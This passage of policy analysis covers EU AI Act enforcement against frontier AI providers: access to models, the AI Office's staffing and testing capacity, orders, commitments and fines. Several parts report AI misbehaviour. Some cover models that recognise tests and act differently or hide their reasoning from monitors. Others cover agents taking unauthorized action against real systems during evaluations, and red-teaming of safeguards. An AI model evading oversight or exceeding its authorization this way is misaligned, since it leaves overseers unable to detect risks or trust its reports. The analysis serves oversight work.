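ENISA's terms fit the defensive purpose much better. If ENISA uses Mythos to scan widely used software and finds 30 unknown flaws, it learns about the model's ability as well as the software. But asking the model to break into a simulated hospital and lock its records would be hard to describe as defensive use. ENISA could argue that every such test serves defence, and Anthropic may have agreed to that, but the contract isn't public.

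At the G7, the "trusted partners" scheme was mainly about defence. NewsX's *Why Anthropic's Mythos Became The Hottest Topic At G7* says the EU was particularly interested in studying Mythos's implications, which is closer to evaluation.

Article 92 doesn't help companies defend themselves, because the Commission can't pass a model on to those that want to scan their systems. In May, an official of the European Central Bank urged European banks to prepare quickly for attacks that use Mythos, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*, and by the time of the G7 no European bank had the model. Even if the Commission had already had its August powers, it could not have used them to get the banks access.

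### How much still depends on consent

The claim that the EU can inspect frontier models only if companies agree rests on several separate premises, and they are not equally strong.

Before 2 August 2026, the Commission had no power to compel access to general-purpose AI models. It could ask Anthropic for access to Mythos but could not fine the company for refusing, which explains most of what happened in the spring. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to compel access and fine companies that refuse.

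The new power probably helped bring about September's agreement, but this one case can't show that it did. ENISA's access became public 39 days after the power began, and the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. However, the American order had also ended by then, and OpenAI had offered a model in May, when nobody could force it to. The Commission hasn't said whether the pressure made a difference.

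**A provider can keep its model off the EU market.** If a model never leaves the company, the Commission has little to rely on beyond the disputed argument that the Act covers a model's whole lifecycle. Its case for access to Mythos 5 is much stronger, because the guidelines count all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come from the same run, as their shared underlying model suggests, Anthropic put that model on the EU market when it sold Fable to Europeans. The Commission could then also demand access to Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could contest the guidelines in court, but the surest way to avoid the demand would be to stop selling Fable in Europe.

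Leaving the EU market would be expensive for an AI company, and complying with EU rules may be cheap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument that AI companies can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documentation. If so, a company has little reason to leave the EU just to avoid its paperwork. But tests that need weights or source code could expose trade secrets, which might give a company more reason to leave.

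**A US order could make compliance illegal.** The June order, as Anthropic described it, covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so the Commission's European testers could not lawfully have used Mythos 5 even in an American data centre. The Commission might have appointed American experts, but its officials could not then have repeated the tests themselves.

The best reply is that such a broad order also takes the model away from European customers, which removes much of the risk the Commission would want to evaluate. Such an order is also hard to keep in place. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans quickly enough, so American customers lost the models as well.

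A narrower order would cause more trouble. If the US government let Anthropic keep selling Fable in Europe but barred foreign governments from examining the weights, the company would have to break US or EU law or leave the EU market. It might succeed in arguing that it should not be fined for obeying its own government, but the Commission could still move to restrict a model it had no way to inspect.

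**Fines and exclusion from the market may not deter a company.** A provider with €30 billion in annual turnover could be fined at most €900 million, about a thousandth of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May. A company that thought an inspection endangered its most valuable secrets might prefer to pay the fine.

Losing the European market would hurt far more, especially as Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026) thought in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the American order could make investors less enthusiastic about Anthropic. A European ban would give them a similar reason to hesitate. No company is publicly known to have refused a formal EU demand so far. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered the Commission's first requests for information.

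It is unclear whether the Commission would carry out the threat. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* notes that even opening investigations could increase tensions with Washington, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Schwab and colleagues also discuss policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

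Europe's need for the models as defensive tools makes this worse. If the Commission banned Mythos, the organisations using it to protect hospitals and power grids would lose it. Anthropic can't lawfully refuse an evaluation of a model on the EU market, but it has no duty to give ENISA the next version for defensive work. Officials who need that voluntary access may hesitate to issue an order.

So the claim is now wrong about the law for models sold in the EU, though it remains largely right for models that aren't sold there. The Commission has not yet shown what happens when a provider refuses access.

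### The British arrangement

The UK's institute has no power to demand access to a model or to make a company change one, yet it has tested more than the EU has. It evaluated Mythos before release, and it also tested GPT-5.5, which it found "reaches a similar level of performance" on cyber tasks. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the institute, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards.

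The main advantage of access by consent is that testing can happen before release, so if testers find a way around a filter, the company can fix it before any customer has the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can also evaluate models before release, but this is doubtful because it isn't settled whether the Act gives the Commission any power over an unreleased model.

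The institute has also learned how testing can go wrong. Schwab and colleagues report that, across ten evaluation runs, the institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unauthorized action against real systems and people. The Commission's testers will face the same danger if they give capable agents realistic tasks, and they have much less experience with it.

But access by agreement ends when the agreement does. The institute did not receive Mythos 5.1, according to an insider cited by Techzine, and it has no right to demand the model. The American order in June also applied to British citizens. If the institute had found a dangerous weakness in Fable 5 and Anthropic had disagreed, the company could have released the model anyway. Testers who rely on invitations also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, a pressure that METR and Redwood described after their work at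 OpenAI.

Britain's approach is closer to the international norm. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

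The survey's data run to 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission's powers began. The survey measures what the rules require, not how many models anyone has tested, so it shows the EU's legal advantage but not Britain's practical one.

To catch up on the practical side, the Commission and ENISA are preparing a blueprint for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that they are developing with the Joint Research Centre. According to Techzine, they planned to finish the platform by the end of 2026.

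In the meantime, the Commission could benefit from the British tests. If the institute gave Anthropic a written report on Fable's safeguards, the company presumably still has it, and the Commission could request it under Article 91. The AI Office could then use the report to decide which safeguards to test first. Anthropic might object that it had promised the British government confidentiality, but the Act makes no general exception for such promises.

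## Whether the AI Office has the people, money and expertise

To make use of its legal access to a model, the Commission needs people who can design tests, computers to run them on and a secure place to work. The AI Office's AI Safety unit is responsible for most of this, and has about 40 people to cover the ten or so companies with the most advanced models. The Act doesn't require the Office to repeat every important test itself. If it did, the critics who say the unit has far too few people would be right.

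### Posts filled and posts planned

In late July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in AI Safety and 34 in Regulation and Compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the safety unit at 36 people, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, put it at 37. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, according to Agence Europe. In September, the New York Times gave a figure of about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

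The AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. The figures below come from Kroet, Eunews (2024), an article by the German MEP Axel Voss in European Business Review, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, and Soares.

| Date | Staff in post | Staff planned |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | | About 100 |
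| May 2024 | | 140 |
| December 2024 | About 85, of whom 30 worked on the AI Act | |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | 35 more by the end of the year |
| November 2025 | | 53 more, for centralised enforcement and a scheme for trying out AI systems under supervision |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 more |

Seven months after the end of 2025, the Office had 145 people. If it had met its target for that year and kept everyone, it would have had at least 160 by the end of the year. But the number working on the Act has grown faster than the total, from about 30 to at least the 72 in the two main enforcement units.

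Soares called the 38 extra posts proposed, which is a safer description than Fortune's, of an expansion already under way. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) is a call for about 40 contract agents during 2027. Recruitment depends on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop it. These are probably mostly the same posts as the 38, so adding the two figures would count many of them twice. Some will go to lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, who will be useful in a case against a provider but won't test its model.

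### Specialists, pay and recruitment rules

Virkkunen's reply stated that most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That implies at least 20 technical specialists, but she didn't say how many can design a test for biological weapons or loss of control. Transformer reported that two recruitment rounds in 2024 had brought 27 technology specialists into the Office as a whole.

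Some of the unit's staff could probably work anywhere in the field. Jan Brauner came from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. But the unit has had trouble keeping people. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined in early 2025 and has since left, according to tportal. Transformer reports that at least two other members of the Office moved to the AI Security Institute in 2025.

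The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Sioli ran it alongside the rest of the Office. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that Delescluse, the new head, had two decades of experience in digital policy. He also has a doctorate in neuroscience, but he hadn't worked directly on AI safety. That matters less if his technical staff are strong, and Möller leads on AI safety.

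Pay is the usual explanation for the hiring trouble. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's advertisements, with little tax to pay, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million. The Commission couldn't match that under any plausible budget. It could do more about the other obstacles, some of which look harder to defend:

- A contract agent gets one year at first, with possible extensions up to a total of six years.
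- Applicants must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. That excludes British, American and Canadian researchers who don't also hold an EU passport.
- Applicants fill in a form for DG CONNECT and register separately with the EU's recruitment office. If a post becomes free, officials search for the best matches and may then ask them to sit a multiple-choice test.

Hiring takes several months, and Uuk told Transformer that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, described an unwritten political wish for a mix of nationalities, which further narrows the choice of candidates. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, an AI policy non-profit, told Politico that the Commission needed to offer secure contracts and direct lines of communication as well as competitive pay.

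The six-year limit seems especially wasteful because someone who spends two years learning how companies run their tests becomes more valuable each year, both to the Office and to the companies.

### Money, computers and secure facilities

Kroet reported that the Commission set up the Office without counting on extra money in the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027. Transformer, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million with which the British institute started. The comparison is rough because the AI Office also promotes AI and writes guidance.

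The AI Office's staff shortage stems more from how the Commission allocates posts than from what they cost. In December 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* gave salaries of about €4,100 to €8,600 a month for legal and policy officers. At those rates, 40 more staff would cost €2 million to €4.1 million a year in salaries. Pensions, equipment and office space would add to this, but the total would still be small for the EU.

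None of the staffing announcements gives a figure for computing power, but the need can be estimated. If a provider hosts the model for the testers, the provider's computers do most of the computation, but for an open-weight model the Commission needs its own computers. The weights of the 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten chips would be just enough to hold them. Two standard servers with eight chips each would leave some memory free for running the model.

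Fine-tuning takes much more memory. A common method that trains every parameter needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.4 terabytes in this case, which requires at least 80 chips. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need less, and an attacker would probably use one of those. The Commission could rent this much computing power, so a lack of hardware is unlikely to stop it from testing a model.

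Secure facilities are a harder problem, because the Office can't rent them from just any provider. The Joint Research Centre is helping to develop a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. It may solve part of the problem, but it shouldn't count as working capacity until testers have used it. The Centre also contributes the expertise of its algorithmic transparency staff, who already work on online platforms.

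### Contractors, the panel and the scientific adviser

In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance with AI safety. A consortium led by Capgemini appears to have won the part on hacking, but the Commission has not announced that the consortium has completed any assessment.

This kind of contract suits the Office well because a contractor can keep a simulated hospital network ready between cases and bring in ten engineers for a month, while the Office would have to employ them all year. But the Office's own staff still have to write the specification and notice if the contractor's test is too easy. With fewer than 40 people and four main risks to cover, the safety unit could have only one or two people who understand a given kind of test well.

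The scientific panel has plenty of expertise but limited time. The European Commission (2025) specified in its call for members that experts serve in a personal capacity for 24 months and may not delegate their responsibilities, so a professor on the panel can't pass the work to her research group. Members must update their declarations of interest when their circumstances change, and the Commission publishes them.

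If each of the panel's 60 members gave it one day a month, they would provide 60 days of work a month, about as much as three full-time employees. They also have other subjects to cover, including cross-border market surveillance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel is better suited to advising the Office on its tests, for example that a two-hour hacking test is too short, than to running a two-week test itself.

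The Office took even longer to find a lead scientific adviser than to find a head of AI safety. Officials first looked within the EU institutions but found nobody suitable (MLex, *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*). External applications closed in December 2024. The post was still empty the following May (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI despite dozens of applications*).

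The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the new lead scientific adviser. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* says he will support the scientific assessment of GPAI models, testing, model evaluation and the Office's work on innovation. Before his appointment, the Office had drawn up its guidelines and overseen the Code without a lead adviser. He still needs a team to carry out the tests he recommends.

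### The comparison with Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. These figures are more than a year old. Even if all 38 people in the EU's safety unit had been technical specialists, the unit would have had fewer than half as many as the British institute.

The institute can also hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and pay more than usual civil service rates. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the institute's founders deliberately freed it from much of the government's bureaucracy. It has published evaluations of Mythos and GPT-5.5.

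But the institute doesn't enforce anything, so its staff don't have to answer complaints, give a company access to the file or write a decision that will hold up in court. The AI Office needs more careful records of its tests, because a company facing a fine will look for mistakes that it might have let pass in a friendly exchange of results. It also needs lawyers for its enforcement work, so comparing the number of technical staff is fairer than comparing totals, but the EU is well behind even on that measure.

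The British institute's funding and hiring rules show that a government can build a strong testing team in a few years. The Commission may not need an identical team, because part of the British one researches new test methods, and the EU can use any results the institute publishes.

### Why the models are getting harder to test

There is good evidence for Virkkunen's remark that advanced models are increasingly hard to assess, even though it could sound like an excuse for a small team.

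Some models recognise tests, as OpenAI's o3 increasingly seemed to do during part of its training. This makes rare behaviour much harder to detect. Suppose a model would attack an outside computer in 2% of real tasks. If it never recognised a test, 300 test runs would almost certainly reveal at least one attack. But if it recognised the test in 90% of runs and never attacked in those, only 0.2% of all runs would contain an attack, and the chance of seeing at least one in 300 runs would fall to about 45%.

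Testers often look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes down while working on a task. That reasoning is useful only if it reflects what drives the model's actions. A model might learn to leave out incriminating steps, use abbreviations that people can't follow, or do more of the work in internal numbers that never become text. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about this in November 2026, apparently because of outside reports rather than a test of its own.

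Agents that work alone for days also produce more text than testers can read. The 300 long hacking attempts in the earlier example would produce 1.5 billion tokens, or roughly 1.1 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 75,000 hours to read them, which is more than 40 working years. Reading a random 1% would take nearly five months. The testers therefore have to search the transcripts with other AI models and then check a sample by hand, although METR and Redwood had trouble with unreliable AI helpers at OpenAI.

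Models also change before a careful test is over. By the time the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, Anthropic already had Mythos 5.1. An evaluation that took three months to prepare, run and analyse could easily describe a model that customers no longer use.

That delay matters less if the evaluation finds a fault in the provider's methods, because a company that stopped its hacking tests after two hours in June probably did the same in September. It matters more if the Office wants to know whether a particular safeguard works, since the company may have replaced it by then. According to Uuk's summary, Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish innovation fund Sitra expects oversight to become even harder as AI does more of its own development.

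### Whether the AI Office can do its job

Voss told Politico in autumn 2026 that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. He had written in 2024 that the Office needed more than 200 people, and pointed out that Virkkunen had promised the Digital Services Act team about 200 staff by the end of 2025. Christoph (2026) adds in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the digital services team could draw on years of experience from EU competition cases. The AI Office has no such experience with frontier models, and the Omnibus has also given it many AI systems to supervise.

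The most specific recommendation on staffing comes from a Pour Demain study that Christoph cites. It found that the staff and budget planned for the Office looked inadequate for enforcement, and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising GPAI models alone. That is more than twice the 72 now in the safety and compliance units, some of whom work on other parts of the Act. Christoph doesn't explain how Pour Demain calculated the figure of 160, but it looks reasonable based on a rough count of the work.

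Suppose a minimum credible evaluation covers one risk in one model and takes six people three months: two specialists in the risk, two people to build and run the tests, one to analyse the results, and a lawyer. That is 18 person-months, or one and a half people working full-time for a year.

| What the Office evaluates each year | Evaluations | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen risk at each of ten companies | 10 | 15 |
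| All four main risks at each of ten companies | 40 | 60 |
| All four risks in two new models from each company | 80 | 120 |

These are only the people who would carry out the evaluations. Others have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents, handle complaints and write decisions. With 160 people, the Office could check all four risks once a year at each company and have about 100 people left for this other work. If it had 72, the same checks would leave only 12, which is clearly not enough. But 72 people could handle ten well-chosen evaluations a year alongside the other work, provided the Office's specialists cover the right risks.

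The main question is therefore whether ten evaluations a year are enough. Article 92 sets no minimum, so the Office can concentrate on the weakest evidence and on the models that could do the most harm. If it chose 10 of the 40 combinations of company and risk at random each year, a badly tested combination would have a 25% chance of being evaluated in the first year and a 58% chance of being evaluated at least once in three years. Officials who read the Model Reports well should find badly tested combinations more often than random selection would.

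The AI Office can also get others to do much of the work. Delescluse said at an event in London that the Commission has ways to make companies use state-of-the-art evaluation methods, which would leave the companies with the cost. External evaluators can give a second opinion, though there are too few of them. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Christoph mentions an international network that includes the EU and the UK and is developing shared approaches to testing.

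The Office can't leave all of the judgement to others. It has to decide which claims to doubt, recognise weak tests, and defend its conclusions against a company that knows the model far better. It should also be able to run at least one difficult evaluation for each of the four main risks without relying on the provider's choice of method. Otherwise a company could answer every criticism by saying the Office doesn't understand the test, and the Office would struggle to prove that it does.

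A small evaluation can still be credible if it begins with a precise question. For the hacking example, the Office would need the helpful-only model, tools at least as good as a capable attacker's, and enough long attempts to tell whether the model succeeds rarely or never. Specialists would have to read a sample of the transcripts, including failures. The Office would also be wise to run the same test on a model that developers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The case of Anthropic's "Hacker-Opus" suggests that a test deserves little trust if it has never detected a model known to misbehave.

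The AI Office probably has enough people to question companies closely and investigate a few serious concerns each year, but not to check every new frontier model independently. Several cases at once would strain it badly, and two formal investigations, of OpenAI and Anthropic, may start within weeks.

### Checking compute and test results

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three non-profits that work on AI policy and safety, wrote to EU leaders with support from two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims, "such as on compute use and evaluation results", as Uuk summarises the letter. Verifying claims would take fewer people than fully evaluating every model, so it should take priority.

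Compute is a good place to start because it leaves records. Suppose a provider declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold, but its records show that 10,000 H100 chips ran for 40 days. At half their peak speed, those chips would have performed about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, roughly twice the declared figure.

The provider might have an honest explanation, since failed experiments and evaluations don't have to count towards the threshold. To check, officials would need the logs that show which programs ran on which chips. They could compare these with cloud invoices or electricity bills, which are harder to alter without an outsider noticing. At full power, the chips alone would use about 6.7 gigawatt-hours in 40 days. Officials couldn't distinguish training from other work using a power bill, but they could use it to detect that a large group of chips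 ran for longer than the company admitted.

The Office could check a provider's evaluation results by repeating part of the provider's test instead of designing a new one. Suppose the provider reports that its model succeeds in 5% of attempts at a cyberattack, but officials rerun the test 20 times and see four successes. If the true rate were 5%, four or more successes would occur only about 1.6% of the time, so the Office would have reason to ask the provider for an explanation.

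Twenty runs would catch a large error but usually miss a moderate one. If the true success rate were 10%, twice what the provider reported, the chance of seeing four or more successes would be only about 13%. The Office could add runs where the difference matters. Repeating a test also repeats its faults, such as a two-hour limit, so some of the staff who check results need to be able to design a better test.

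## What the Commission can do with its findings

In the invented case, the Commission's experts found that the 400-billion-parameter model could exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems if it had five days instead of two hours. The Commission can respond to such a finding by ordering the provider to act, accepting a binding promise from it, fining it or, in the worst case, taking the model off the EU market. Only some of these steps require the Commission to have tested the model first.

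### Orders under Article 93

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate". These requests are effectively orders, because a provider that doesn't comply can be fined.

| Measure | Does it need an Article 92 evaluation first? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and the provider's EU representative | No | Publish a missing summary of the training data |
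| Mitigate a systemic risk | Yes, and the evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" at EU level | Add a filter that stops long hacking tasks |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No | Stop offering the model in the EU |

The order to comply doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duties to test a model and reduce its systemic risks. If officials read the provider's transcripts and conclude, without running any tests, that the two-hour limit made its hacking evaluation worthless, they can't use this order to demand a better one. The Commission could fine the provider for breaching Article 55, but it would have to evaluate the model before ordering the provider to mitigate the risk.

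Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation to order a stronger filter but not to ban the model. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, writes that the Commission can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall "in serious cases", but Article 93 contains no such condition.

The general principle of proportionality has much the same effect, though. EU courts expect the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that would solve the problem. If a filter would have been enough, a ban would be hard to defend, and someone usually has to test the model to find that out. The Commission's testing capacity therefore matters for a ban too, even though the law doesn't require an evaluation. Testing is unnecessary only when the documents provide enough evidence, for example if the provider's own report shows that the model gives reliable help with a nerve agent and the provider sold it anyway.

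A restriction can also be mild. The Commission might let the provider keep selling the model but allow only vetted security firms to run it for days at a time. This would closely resemble mitigation, and the provider would probably argue that the Commission had called it a restriction to avoid doing an evaluation. Article 93 doesn't clearly separate the two.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall also covers copies that customers already have. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can do both at once by switching off access. A provider can't practically recall an open-weight model, because it doesn't know who has downloaded the file.

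### Binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to mitigate an EU-level risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission does this, so the Commission could secure a safeguard that it couldn't yet order.

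Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law. The provider avoids that finding, and the Commission gets a result without having to prove its case.

A provider's commitment is of almost no use to the Commission if nobody can check it, as with a promise to "strengthen safeguards where appropriate". A much better commitment would specify that, within 30 days, only vetted firms will be able to run tasks longer than two hours, and that an outside evaluator will try to get around the restriction every three months. The Commission's officials need enough expertise to tell these two kinds of offer apart, because the provider knows its model far better than they do.

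The consequences of breaking a binding commitment are also less clear than they should be. The Digital Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, expressly allows fines for breaking a binding commitment about an AI *system*, but Article 101 has no such ground for models. The European Commission can reopen closed proceedings, but it might have to prove the original breach. It could also argue that a binding commitment counts as a measure requested under Article 93, though this is a less natural reading.

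The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments about AI systems. Neither the Act's articles on fines and measures for models nor the Procedural Regulation requires the same for commitments about models, so outsiders may have to rely on the Commission to publish those terms voluntarily.

### Whether the Commission can order interim measures

Under Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation, the European Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It must first make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on a first examination. The matter must also be urgent due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. PPC Land reported that this power was already in the March draft.

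The AI Act itself doesn't mention interim measures against GPAI providers, which is a problem because an implementing act can't add to the law it carries out. The Omnibus recitals on EUR-Lex reflect this limit. They describe implementing acts as a way to harmonise how rules are implemented, and leave changes to non-essential parts of a law to delegated acts.

The Procedural Regulation cites two legal bases, and neither fits interim measures well. Article 92(6) of the Act covers the arrangements for evaluations, and an order to keep a model off the market isn't an evaluation. Article 101(6) of the Act covers proceedings that may end in a fine, but Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation applies before those proceedings open. Article 1, which sets out the Regulation's scope, also omits interim measures.

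By contrast, the Council wrote the Commission's power to order interim measures in competition cases into the main regulation on those cases, and Parliament and the Council did the same in the Digital Services Act (DSA). When they gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems in July 2026, they also wrote those powers into the AI Act and left matters such as access to the file to implementing acts.

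The Commission's best defence is that Article 5(3) doesn't create a new power. Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model without an evaluation and before opening proceedings. On this view, Article 5(3) only describes how to use that power in an emergency, and adds a condition by requiring signs of an infringement.

The wording gives this defence some support. Article 94 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, gives GPAI providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under Article 18, a company normally has at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts against it. The authority can act first if the matter is urgent for reasons of health, safety or other public interests, wording very close to that of Article 5(3). But this is only an exception to the right to comment, and the authority still needs another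 provision that gives it the power to act.

An implementing act probably can't create an independent power to order interim measures, but an individual order could survive in court if the Commission also based it on Article 93. The Commission also has a practical reason to do this, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but doesn't mention interim measures.

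Experience in competition law suggests that the Commission would rarely use such orders. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp free of charge until it reaches a final decision. *A rare show of force*, by the law firm Houthoff, treats the case as unusual and describes the Commission's earlier use of interim measures as sparing. According to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, the Commission opened the investigation in December 2025, sent its objections in February and issued the order on 9 June. Six months is quick for a competition case but would be far too slow if criminals were already using a model to attack hospitals.

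### How large a fine can be

The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page allows the Commission to fine a GPAI provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to answer a request for documents or information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

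The ceiling for all four is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Take a provider with a turnover of €20 billion:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

This is more than €15 million, so the ceiling is €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million:

3% × €100 million = €3 million

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15%.

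For AI systems, Article 99 caps fines on small companies at the *lower* of the two limits, and the Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. If the company with €100 million in turnover qualified as a small mid-cap, its maximum fine for an ordinary breach concerning an AI system would be €3 million. Article 101 contains no such relief, although the Commission must still keep every fine proportionate.

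Article 99(5) sets a maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for giving false or incomplete information to national authorities and certification bodies. Christoph wrongly applies this limit to GPAI providers that ignore a request for information or refuse access. A chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows it separately from the limit for GPAI providers.

The other mistake is in INNOQ's *Article 100*, a page in an online guide to the Act, which gives a limit of €30 million or 7% for providers that withhold information. The text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* shows that the 7% limit, with an alternative of €35 million, is for prohibited practices. A company that develops a GPAI model could face that limit if it also sold a banned AI system, but not for withholding documents about the model.

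If the 1% limit applied to misleading answers about models, the company with €20 billion in turnover would risk only €200 million for hiding a failed test, but €600 million for the breach that the test revealed. It would then have a reason to hide the test. Because the maximum fine is the same for both, it gains much less by doing so. The lower limit does apply to misleading answers about AI systems, so a false answer about ChatGPT as a system could carry a lower maximum fine than a false answer about the model behind it.

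It is also uncertain whose turnover counts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* interprets the 3% as a share of the whole group's turnover, but Article 101 mentions only the providers' turnover. Suppose a subsidiary with a turnover of €200 million develops a model for a group with a turnover of €100 billion. The maximum fine would be €15 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts and €3 billion if the group's does. Freshfields' reading matches how EU competition law treats corporate groups. It would also prevent a company from lowering its maximum fine by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

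The fine can be far below the ceiling. The Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made, either as binding commitments or under the Code of Practice. Signing the Code could therefore reduce a fine, though presumably not for a company that didn't follow it.

The Commission also seems unable to charge model providers periodic penalty payments, which regulators often use against companies that stall. Article 101 mentions such payments when it explains how to set the amount, but it doesn't give the Commission a power to impose them. For AI systems, the AI Office can impose them at up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, which would be about €2.7 million a day for the larger company in the example. A model provider that refuses access for three months may pay no more than one that refuses for three weeks,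 unless the Commission considers the delay when it sets the fine.

### How a provider can defend itself

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. Under the Commission's Procedural Regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, which the Commission can extend. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that only contain evidence. Fifty pages should be enough for most arguments about a model test, because the transcripts and statistics can go in the annexes.

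**Access to the file.** Once the provider receives the preliminary findings, it can see every document they mention, except for confidential passages. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full file without redactions, but the provider's own employees can't. The Commission may still withhold particularly sensitive documents from the outside experts. These limits protect other companies' secrets, but the engineers who built the disputed test may have to explain it to the outside experts without seeing all the evidence against the provider.

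The provider cannot see internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel. If a case begins with a qualified alert, the provider may therefore never see how the panel's members argued about the alert.

Companies must mark their business secrets, and the Commission can ask them to justify each one and supply a version of the material without them. If a company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. If the Commission wants to disclose something a company calls confidential, the company has one week to object.

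People who voluntarily give the Commission documents for proceedings are taken to agree that the provider may get access to them under these rules, which could worry whistleblowers. The Commission can hide names and, in exceptional cases, whole documents. But if an engineer hands over an internal test log, her employer's outside lawyers might still read it.

The Commission has five years from the day an infringement ends to impose a fine. A request for information about the infringement restarts that period. For example, if an infringement ended on 31 August 2026 and the Commission sent a request on 6 November 2026, it would have until November 2031. Later steps, such as a request for access or an invitation to a dialogue, could restart the period again, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years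 to collect it.

Conduct from before 2 August 2026 is harder to fine, because Article 101 didn't yet apply. A provider could argue that a fine for something it had finished doing by then would be retroactive punishment, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights restricts. This argument could matter for the break-ins of July 2026. The Commission could avoid most of the difficulty by focusing on failures that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that the provider never corrected.

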